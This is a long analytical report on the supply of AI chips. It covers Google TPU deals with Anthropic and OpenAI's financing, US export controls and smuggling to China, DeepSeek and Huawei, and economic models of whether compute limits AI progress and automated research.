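In a shortage, chips go mostly to customers who can commit money years ahead or who have a supplier willing to help them pay. Anthropic fits both descriptions. In October 2025 it announced a deal with Google for up to one million TPUs, some rented through Google's cloud and others bought. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic had placed a $10 billion TPU order that Broadcom, Google's partner in making the chips, had earlier attributed to an unnamed customer.

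In April 2026 Broadcom agreed to supply Anthropic with another five gigawatts (GW) of TPU capacity from 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Companies now measure orders this big by the power the chips will draw. If each chip needed about 2 kW, including cooling and other overheads, as an Ironwood TPU does, 5 GW would run 2.5 million chips. That is nearly five times the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

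OpenAI's announced chip deals are larger than the binding commitments behind them. Its plan with Broadcom covers 10 GW of custom chips by 2029, but Broadcom has described a contractual commitment for only 1.3 GW, in 2027. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 GW of Nvidia systems, but it ended up investing $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round of early 2026. In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 GW of GPUs and gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as the purchases went ahead.

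When a supplier invests in a customer, much of the money can come back as orders. The supplier gains a sale and a stake, and the customer gets chips it couldn't otherwise afford. The supplier also takes on more risk, because it loses both its stake and the future orders if the customer fails. Rival customers without such a backer have to raise the cash themselves.

Lenders are now involved on a similar scale. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has teamed up with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 GW of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion pays for 1 GW for Anthropic. At that price, 20 GW would cost $700 billion.

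A company can secure data-centre capacity by guaranteeing another company's lease payments, without paying anything at first. TeraWulf, which started in bitcoin mining, needed loans to build at Lake Mariner, its data-centre site in New York State. Its tenant, a young cloud company called Fluidstack, was too small for lenders to rely on its rent. Google agreed to cover Fluidstack's lease payments if Fluidstack didn't make them. In August 2025 it raised this guarantee to about $3.2 billion and received rights to about 14% of TeraWulf's shares.

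Google has also started selling TPUs outright. It delivered the first systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, but its finance chief said most of the revenue would come in 2027, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog.

### Have TPUs reduced concentration?

TPUs have reduced Nvidia's dominance in chip design. Without them, Nvidia would have had 84% of the shipments in Voronoi's count. The real effect is probably smaller, since Google would have bought more Nvidia GPUs and other designers might have sold more too.

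TPUs have so far concentrated the ownership of AI computing power. Google owns more of it than anyone else because of its TPUs, which make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. Selling TPUs outright could begin to reverse this concentration. A customer that owns its chips can keep using them even if Google wants the capacity back, though the customer still depends on Google for the compiler and the next generation of chips.

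Access to chips is harder to judge. Anthropic can use competition between its suppliers to negotiate, because it uses TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It is by far the largest user of Trainium, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* by You, Somala and Edelman. SemiAnalysis argues that TPUs help customers "even before turning one on", because Nvidia has to offer better terms to keep them. But Google also invests in Anthropic, rents it computing capacity and competes with it through Gemini, while Nvidia competes less with its customers.

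TPUs have therefore weakened Nvidia's position and moved some of its power to Google, though both companies still depend on the same factories.

### Researchers with few chips

University researchers work on a completely different scale. In 2024 Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers for *$100K or 100 Days* and found that they typically had between one and eight GPUs for a project. The sample is small, but other evidence points the same way. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often research papers name each chip:

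| Chip | Papers naming it | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 15,327 | +0.4% |
| H100 and H200 | 9,823 | +111% |
| RTX 4090, a gaming card | 6,557 | +9% |
| B100, B200 and B300 | 902 | about 4.5 times as many |

These counts include company papers, and researchers may name a chip they don't own. Still, they name a gaming card with 24 GB of memory two-thirds as often as the H100 and H200 combined.

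Universities also build few of the best-known models now. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023.

Public programmes give researchers access to chips, but only in small numbers. A pilot of the US National AI Research Resource has given researchers time on donated and government computers since 2024. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Grace Hopper chips, each with a GPU similar to the H100. By the end of that year, Anthropic alone was using more than 200 times as much computing power as Isambard-AI has.

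But researchers can do a lot without training a large model from scratch. Companies and non-profits release open-weight models, which anyone can download, study and modify. Kishnani and colleagues fine-tuned one with 31 billion parameters for $56. The *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold in about two years, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens.

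Careful engineering can also reduce the GPU time needed to train a model. Khandelwal and colleagues worked out that four GPUs could reproduce Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, or 2.7 times as many GPU-days.

The shortage therefore limits which questions academics can study more than whether they can use a good model. They can download a model to study how it behaves or adapt it to a new task. A downloaded model is much less useful for finding out how batch size or an optimiser affects training, because that requires many runs from scratch. Marek and colleagues, for instance, had too small a computing budget to tune the baseline for a model of only 1.3 billion parameters. The supply of open weights also depends on companies, which can stop releasing them.

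### The American export rules

Since October 2022 the US has restricted the supply of advanced chips to China, which has skilled engineers and large technology companies. These restrictions are the closest thing to an experiment on how a chip shortage affects AI development.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

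TPP = peak TFLOP/s × bits per number

An H100 reaches 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 15,800. The original rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links.

In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by replacing the link-speed test with one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has plenty of memory.

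| Chip | Peak BF16 (TFLOP/s) | NVLink, one way (GB/s) | HBM | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 450 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 15,800 |
| H800 | 989 | 200 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 15,800 |
| H20 | 148 | 450 | 96 GB | 4.0 | 2,400 |
| H200 | 989 | 450 | 141 GB | 4.8 | 15,800 |

The H800 is as fast as an H100 until chips have to exchange a lot of data. The H20 takes nearly seven times as long as an H100 to do large matrix multiplications, which makes it poor for training. But its ridge point is only 37 FLOP per byte, compared with 295 for the H100, so it is well suited to generating answers, where memory bandwidth limits speed. The H200 is the same model Nvidia sells elsewhere, not a reduced version.

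American policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes one group with almost free access, one with none, and a middle group, including India, Poland and Israel, with a cap on each country's total. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The administration had begun requiring licences for the H20 in April and relaxed the requirement in July, but Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the chip to encourage companies to buy domestic ones.

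President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The formal rule followed in January 2026, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions. Nvidia couldn't export more than half the number it shipped to customers in the US, and the exports couldn't reduce the supply available to those customers. The chips also had to pass through the US for testing, where the government charged a 25% tariff.

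Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that by May, US officials had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

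By then, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not yet allowed them into mainland China. They would have added 50% to the computing power that Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips.

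An American rule took effect on 19 November 2026 to stop large-scale renting. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes an exemption for American companies that report monthly.

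The threshold equals about 760 H100s. A Chinese developer could therefore still rent a useful cluster without a licence, but not one as large as a leading company's. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the full effect won't be visible before 2027.

The legal basis is also disputed. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already covered such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, because nobody ships anything to the user.

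If chips are scarce, keeping them from China should make more available elsewhere without costing Nvidia much. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The same article reports that Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were already waiting. In March, Nvidia had already halted H200 production at about 250,000 chips while it waited for Beijing and used the capacity for Rubin instead, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

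### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

The best-known Chinese response to the restrictions is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s in about two months. The run took 2.79 million GPU-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek noted that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

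DeepSeek saved most of its computation through the model's design. Only 37 billion of V3's parameters are active for each token, and the main run used 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that run took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B.

DeepSeek did some of its engineering to work around the H800's slow links. It avoided tensor parallelism, which depends on fast links within a server. It sent each token to experts in at most four servers and set aside 20 of each GPU's 132 cores for moving data. It also arranged the pipeline so that chips computed while exchanging data, and did most of the multiplications in FP8. By the same FLOP estimate, the H800s reached about 35% of their BF16 peak, not far below the 38–43% that Meta reported on unrestricted H100s, though DeepSeek's use of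 FP8 inflates its figure.

V3 is good evidence that engineers can work around slow links between chips, but much weaker evidence that they can work around a shortage of chips. The H800 had the full arithmetic speed of an H100, Nvidia was allowed to sell it until October 2023, and 2,048 H800s was a modest number even for a Chinese company. The mixture-of-experts design and FP8 also save money on any hardware, so DeepSeek might have chosen them anyway.

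Under the new rule, a Chinese company would need a licence to rent 2,048 H100s in one data centre. It could rent about 760 without a licence, and training DeepSeek-V3 on that many would have taken about five months.

### Huawei's chips

If Huawei could make enough good accelerators, American controls would matter much less. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower than Nvidia's. Its most powerful, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100. Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Fubon's higher estimate of Nvidia's shipments, 8.2 million chips, would make Huawei's share smaller.

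Much of that production depends on foreign parts or slower memory:

| Huawei's 2026 chips | Number | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled Samsung HBM and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Chinese factories would therefore supply HBM for only 16% of the chips. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. This forecast depends on uncertain estimates of how much memory Chinese companies can make, but even if smugglers brought in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

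Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips on fast links, while Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72. This helps a Huawei cluster compete with an Nvidia one, but it doesn't increase the total number of chips. Huawei's largest known site, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei's software is less mature too. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's successor to V3, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its models on Western hardware.

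McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei can't catch up and that the US should keep its export controls. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Huawei has indeed overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power there. But according to Epoch AI's analysis, Huawei's output is limited by memory supply rather than demand, so further lost Nvidia sales won't increase it for now. Huang's argument is stronger over a decade, because guaranteed customers give Chinese memory and chip makers the money and confidence to expand.

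### How many chips are smuggled?

Smugglers have brought far more chips into China than early cases suggested. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's computing power, had reached the country illegally by the end of 2025. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two methods to make the estimate. It first used indictments and press reports to count chips that had allegedly gone missing outside China, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted this count for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling, using a median detection rate of 25%, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sold, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI averaged simulated results from the two methods to get the final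 figure.

The detection rate is little more than an educated guess, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Half of the alleged diversion comes from a single US indictment whose allegations haven't been proved in court. CNAS (2025) estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Both later estimates build on the CNAS model, so the rough agreement among all three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

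Trade records are a more independent clue. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Chinese developers remain much closer to the frontier than you would expect from their share of chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months, on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to DIGITIMES, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found an even smaller gap, with American and Chinese models taking turns at the top of some rankings. Epoch AI had earlier put open-weight models about three months behind the best models of any kind. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag partly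 measure the same thing. All three measurements predate autumn 2026.

The lag between Chinese and American models is, by itself, a poor measure of the gap in chips. If 72% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are in the US, and Chinese companies can use 2.8 million, the American total is about five times as large. The world's operating stock roughly tripled in 2025. At that growth rate, China would be about 18 months behind if a country's models depended only on its total computing power, which is more than twice the measured average lag.

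Several things could explain the difference. A single company trains each model, so the number of chips one developer can gather matters more than the national total. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models. The export controls have also changed too often, and been weakened too much by stockpiling, smuggling and rentals, to provide a clean test of their effect.

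The lag could just as easily overstate the effect of the controls. American companies were already ahead in 2022, and they have far more money to spend. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably buy fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. China has also kept out chips that the US had approved for export.

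Benchmarks don't measure all the harm a chip shortage can do. A company with few chips may train one excellent model but have to limit how many people can use it, or run fewer experiments for the next one. DeepSeek's delay with Huawei's hardware is more direct evidence of this harm than any benchmark ranking, but it is a single case reported by one analyst firm.

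## Does the supply of chips set the pace of AI progress?

A shortage of good chips can hold back a single company, as DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's hardware suggests. It takes a longer argument to show that chip supply sets the pace of the whole field. That argument has four premises:

1. Models become more capable as developers use more computing power.
2. Developers can get more computing power only from more chips or faster ones.
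3. Chipmakers can't expand supply much faster than they already do.
4. Nothing else, such as better algorithms, can take the place of computing power.

Each premise is partly true. The weakest is the claim that nothing can take the place of computing power.

### Computing power and capability

The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Capability has also risen, with the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, increasing by 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

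*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope equivalent to about 15 ECI points for every tenfold increase in training computation. This may overstate the effect of computing power, because newer models usually also have better algorithms.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes with nearly the same algorithms. The paper measures ability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training computation in a nearly straight line, and one slope fitted both families well (R² = 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for how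 the developers had balanced model size against data). This is good evidence that computing power itself raises capability, though it comes from only two families.

The link is much weaker from one flagship model to the next. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at many tasks but probably took less computation to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had trained each earlier generation with roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern.

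OpenAI broke the pattern by changing how it trained its models. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take about 100 times as much computation as post-training, in which developers refine what the model does. In late 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning on a larger scale to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this let developers cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on post-training stays at $2 million.

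Some of the computation saved in training is needed later, when the model is used, because a reasoning model writes much more text for each answer. OpenAI's total use of computing power also kept growing. Its spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, not final training runs or serving users.

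Reasoning models also coincided with faster progress. The rate since September 2024 has been 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Yet most of the best models up to late 2025 had used less than three times GPT-4's training computation. The size of the final training run is therefore a poor guide to progress over a year or two. Total computing, including experiments and generating answers, is a better guide.

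Scaling up post-training can't deliver gains for little extra computation for long, because once post-training takes up much of the training computation, tripling it takes nearly as much as tripling the whole training run. For that reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra topped the ECI a year later with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but outsiders can't check the prediction because training figures for models since 2024 are too scarce.

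### Where the extra computing power came from

More and faster chips explain only part of the fivefold yearly growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that each year, training runs have become about 1.4 times as long and the computing power of their hardware has grown about 2.4-fold.

That 2.4-fold growth came from using both more chips and faster ones. Nvidia's peak BF16 speed per GPU rose about 1.6-fold a year between the A100 and the B200. If the chips in leading runs improved at that rate, the number of chips in those runs grew about 1.5-fold a year.

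| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the fivefold growth, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.6× | 31% |
| More chips | 1.5× | 24% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| Remainder | 1.5× | 25% |

The rest may come from higher utilisation, narrower number formats or differences between the sets of models behind the estimates. The table's rough figures suggest that chips account for a little over half the growth.

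The other sources of growth are limited. A chip that already runs at 40% of its peak can't become more than 2.5 times as productive in the same number format. Epoch AI considers training runs of more than a year unlikely, and on current trends leading runs would reach that length around 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold.

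Developers can also get chips for a large training run by taking them from other work. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 could have done that in about a day at 40% of their peak speed, so the world has far more chips than any one run uses. A bigger run mostly leaves fewer chips for experiments, serving customers, or other companies.

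OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world total has grown by raising money and taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that this faster growth has to end, perhaps within a few years. The five leading developers used about 38% of operating chips in December 2025. If their use grew fivefold each year while the world's stock tripled, they would be using every chip in about two years and could then grow only as fast as the world's supply.

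### How long can supply keep growing?

Memory and advanced wafers are the main limits on chip production for now, and both take years to expand. New chip capacity is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, while training computation is growing fivefold. Returning to the faster growth of 2023 would take enormous spending as well as new factories. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

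In 2024 Epoch AI judged that chip production and power supplies would probably allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. To reach it by the end of 2030, the largest training runs would have to triple in size each year from mid-2025, which is slower than the past trend but a little faster than chip sales are currently growing.

That forecast is still achievable given the construction since then. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At 40% of peak speed, Hyperion could do about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, or 4.6 × 10²⁸ in a year. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need more than four Hyperion-sized sites for a year, so the forecast depends on rapid construction well after 2028.

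Others expect growth to slow sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. OpenAI's spending projections, which Whitfill and colleagues use, stay close to the past trend until about 2028 and then fall below it.

Whitfill and colleagues work out what such a slowdown would do to capability, with a simple rule:

future growth of time horizon = future growth of computing power × (past growth of time horizon / past growth of computing power)

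Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale. If growth in computing power slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, its logarithmic growth rate would fall by 43%. The time horizon, which doubled every 7 months on average from 2019 to 2025, would then take about 12 months to double.

Under OpenAI's projections, models would reach a time horizon of one month at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years rather than four, because more of the progress would have to happen after the slowdown.

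This forecast assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as companies add computing power for experiments, so it rules out the possibility that clever researchers, human or artificial, could make up for a shortage of chips. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected a milder effect, in which limits on computing power would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat and more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

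### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training computation a given level of capability takes each year. If progress is threefold a year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today could be matched with 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after. The measure includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

Anson Ho's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) collects the main estimates. The table adds a higher one from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025).

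| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), for 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | about 3.5× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 2–50× |
| Ho's own guess (2026) | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, for 2023–2025 | 16–60× | |

The estimates differ so much partly because there is little data. One common method is to find models that reach the same capability with less and less computation and fit a line through them. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the computation. A line through those two models alone would imply progress of about 244 million-fold (5¹²) a year.

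MIRI's figure is also an estimate of catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. Developers can often reduce that computation through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training computation. But somebody still has to train the large model first, so MIRI's estimate is a better guide to how fast followers can catch up than to how fast the leaders can advance without more chips.

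If training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, "effective" computation grows 15-fold, and algorithms supply 41% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms instead improve tenfold, as Ho guesses, their share is 59%. If growth in computing power then fell to 2.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, overall progress would slow by 26% in the first case and 18% in the second, compared with 43% under Whitfill and colleagues' rule. How much the supply of chips matters therefore depends largely on whether algorithms would keep improving as fast when computing power grows more slowly.

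### Algorithms that need more computing power

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the best reason to doubt that better algorithms would make up for a shortage of chips. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade, such as newer optimisers and ways of normalising numbers. Most changes saved less than half the computation, and all of them together reduced it less than tenfold. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

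The missing progress seems to come from innovations that help more at larger scale. The most important was the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance and about 1/29 to reach a higher one.

Another such innovation came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which showed that developers should increase data and model size in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain at the computing budgets of 2023. Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

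If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as developers add chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training computation. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and raising algorithm quality to 1,000 changes nothing until computation also rises.

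The experiments were small, however, with models of at most 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated their results across at least five orders of magnitude of computation. Ho, who spoke to Gundlach, believes a shortage of computing power kept the experiments small. The study also left out post-training, and it relied on other researchers' estimates of the effect of better data.

Data may be the bigger omission. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better training data explains most of the gains. To show how much companies value it, he cites the revenues of two data-labelling firms, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. Epoch AI finds that data quality explains the latest gains better than scale does, because models improved considerably in a year when training computation hardly grew. Better data might also be easier to produce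 without more chips, though synthetic data and distillation both need large models to generate text.

### Would automated researchers run out of chips?

AI systems that can do research are the main reason to think algorithms could improve faster than hardware. A company could add many automated researchers without hiring anyone, and each improvement would make the next generation of them better or cheaper to run. But they would still have to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small models but not in large ones. If only large experiments can reveal which ideas hold up, the supply of chips may limit progress however many automated researchers there are.

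Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing power to researchers by σ%. A common formula for research output, with computing power K and labour L equally important, is

output = (½ K^r + ½ L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

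With K and L both at 1, output is 1. The table shows output when AI multiplies the labour but computing power stays the same.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling. With σ at 0.5, no number of researchers can more than double it.

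Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power (σ) from the spending of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, that gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean researchers can replace computing power easily.

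But leading models also grew during those years, so each full-size experiment required more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

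Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and the lower estimate partly reflects it. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, or nine times as much as final training runs. A wrong ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time, and nobody has shown that it stayed constant.

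Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ. They ask instead how much a better model has to speed up research before progress in AI would keep accelerating without more chips or people. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research productivity per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both are assumed to triple every year, so the return is 1. A model gains 6.5 ECI points when algorithmic efficiency rises 2.72-fold (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale). Each ECI point would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive.

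The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think that the engineers probably overestimated their gain, and that the gain per point is rising.

Their threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the reported 9%. If much of the measured progress instead comes from scaling up training, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation helps organise the evidence, but it can't yet show which side of the threshold the industry is on.

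In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two authors conclude that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Ho leans the other way because he expects strong computing bottlenecks, but he gives a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold within a year. Some models leave the question out, including *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which studies when AI can replace human researchers but doesn't cover shortages of computing power for training or experiments.

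Automated researchers also run on accelerators. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. By October, Epoch AI found that its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Even if AI labour can replace some experiments, a company needs chips to produce that labour.

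### Chips also influence which ideas succeed

The available chips can influence which research ideas succeed, even if they don't set the pace of progress. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

The Transformer suits GPUs better than the LSTM does. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, which leaves most of a GPU idle, while a Transformer processes a whole training sequence at once in large matrix multiplications. But this fit with the chips doesn't fully explain the Transformer's success, because it also beat the LSTM when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by number of operations instead of running time.

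Their comparison can't show what other designs might have achieved. A method that runs slowly on GPUs and TPUs is expensive to test at scale, so researchers may abandon it before learning whether it works. Engineers also adapt promising designs to the chips, for example by choosing the size of attention heads to suit TPUs.

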